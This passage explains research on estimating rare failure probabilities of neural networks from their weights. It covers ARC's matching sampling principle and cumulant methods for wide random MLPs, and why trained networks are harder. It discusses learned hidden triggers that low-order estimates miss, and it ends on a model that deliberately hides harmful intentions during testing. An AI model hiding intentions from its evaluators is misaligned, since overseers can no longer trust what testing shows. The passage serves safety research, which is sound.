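ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that if we can estimate something by running a network on random inputs, we can estimate it at least as well by reasoning from the network's structure, with about the same amount of computation.

The precise version in Alignment Research Center's account divides the input into a context c and a random part x. For every network design M, there should be an estimator G that works for all possible weights θ. For each set of weights, G receives an explanation π of the network's structure, which may be about as long as the list of weights. For any tolerance ε, G must take no more time than about 1/ε² runs of the network, and its error must satisfy

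E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].

The right-hand side is the average squared error from 1/ε² random samples. The context is needed because, if G had to estimate only one number, the explanation could simply contain it. With many contexts, there are too many answers to write down.

G must also be "mechanistic", a word ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, G must not assume that inputs it hasn't checked behave like those it has. Suppose the structure of a function of n bits suggests an average output of 0, but the output is 1 on all 100 inputs that G checks. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the known structure connects those 100 inputs with the rest.

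Matching sampling is a low standard for rare events. Suppose the event has probability p in every context and the budget is N = 1/ε² samples. The allowed squared error is then about p/N. An estimator that always returned zero would have a squared error of p², which is within the limit whenever p is below about 1/N. With a budget of a million samples, it would be accurate enough for a one-in-a-billion failure. ARC expects that an estimator good enough to match sampling on every network would do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones, but the principle doesn't imply this.

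### Estimates for wide random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) showed that such estimates are possible for simple networks. The networks have fully connected layers of n units each. The weights are random but are given to the estimator, and the task is to estimate the particular network's average output over normally distributed inputs.

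Wu and colleagues pass an approximate description of the activations from layer to layer instead of running the network. They use cumulants, which are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the third-order ones measure how lopsided the distribution is. For a normal distribution, all cumulants above the second order are zero. The input to each unit in a wide random network is nearly normal, so the first few orders are enough to approximate it.

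We can work through the simplest version by hand. In the first hidden layer, the input to a unit has a mean of 0 and a variance of about 2. The unit is a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so its output has a mean of 0.56 and a variance of 0.68. The input to a unit in the next layer is a weighted sum of these outputs. If the weights add up to 1, this input has a mean of 0.56. The squares of the weights add up to about 2, so its variance is about 1.36. We repeat these two steps for each layer until we reach the output. The calculation uses the actual weights, so its result differs from network to network.

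More precise versions also track covariances and higher-order cumulants. With cumulants up to order K, the mean squared error falls as 1/nᴷ as the network's width n grows. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers, their best method can match the accuracy of sampling in about 1/n of the time. The proof covers units whose output is a polynomial function of their input, and it requires a fairly small error. In tests on ReLU networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations as sampling.

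For the rare-event test, Wu and colleagues made the final unit output 1 if its input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so its average output was the probability that the input exceeded 3. They gave the method about as much computation as 5,695 random samples would need. With that much computation, plain sampling is useless for probabilities much below 2 in 10,000. The new method still had a relative error of less than 30% at about 2 in a million, and it did better than every alternative they tried down to about 2 in 100 million. At still lower probabilities, no method did much better than always estimating zero.

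Third-order cumulants can improve an estimate of a rare output's probability, but they are not always enough. If the input to the final unit is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, it exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135. A third-order cumulant of 0.1, which is a slight lopsidedness, raises this to 0.0019. At a threshold of 5, the same correction triples the probability. A correction that large means that the neglected higher orders probably matter too, so an approximation that works near the centre can fail far out in the tail, as the bell curve does for 700 heads.

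The method also gets worse with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its error grows as (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, while the error of sampling doesn't grow with depth. With eight hidden layers and a width of 256, tracking cumulants up to the fourth order was already less efficient than sampling. The comparisons count arithmetic operations, but in running time the method is often slower than sampling because its implementation isn't optimised.

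### Why trained networks are harder

These results rely on random weights, and training can make some of the neglected cumulants important. Suppose the input to the final unit is again normal with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but the network has learned a trigger that adds 10 for one input in a million. The input to the final unit then exceeds 5 with a probability of about 1.3 in a million, mostly because of the trigger. The trigger changes the variance by only 0.0001 and the third-order cumulant by 0.001, so a method that stops at the third order gives a probability of about 0.3 in a million and misses the dominant pathway.

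Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* proposes to solve this by giving the estimator "advice" about which higher-order cumulants to track. The advice would grow during training, with a small update after each step. ARC compares the plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and the update as the inductive step. It expects the inductive step to be much harder. In its earlier account, ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the last layer of weights.

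*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later overview by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case in which an estimator uses advice about structure, and that continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign. Finding a network's structure may also require following its training, not just studying the finished network. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, no practical analysis of the finished network could find the hidden structure.

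A further problem is that the prompts people send to a language model don't follow a normal distribution. We can find out how often people ask for homework help only by counting. The overview accepts sampling to learn about the inputs, because they haven't been trained to look harmless, as a model might have been. It still requires the analysis of the model itself to be mechanistic.

### Finding the main mechanism and adding up all of them

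The persona studies and ARC's estimates have different aims. Interpretability researchers usually look for a mechanism that a person can understand and then change. ARC wants an explanation that an algorithm can use to calculate a probability, even if it is as long as the network itself and no person could follow it.

If many small mechanisms share most of the risk, someone who finds and removes the largest one might not know how much risk is left. A good estimate from the weights would give the total risk, even if it didn't identify the mechanisms.

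Reducing the risk doesn't necessarily require naming them either. Wu and colleagues' estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so a developer could in principle adjust the weights to lower it, as ordinary training lowers the average error. Wu and colleagues tried this on a small scale by training a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates are guaranteed to be accurate only for random networks.

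If one mechanism does dominate, the two tasks are nearly the same. When a mechanism accounts for 99% of the risk, finding it and calculating its probability gives the total to within about 1%. The Alignment Research Center relies on a similar argument for a model that deliberately hides harmful intentions during testing. Such a model would cause harm deliberately far more often than by accident, so an estimator would only have to detect that the model deliberately causes harm under some conditions, rather than add up every possible accident.
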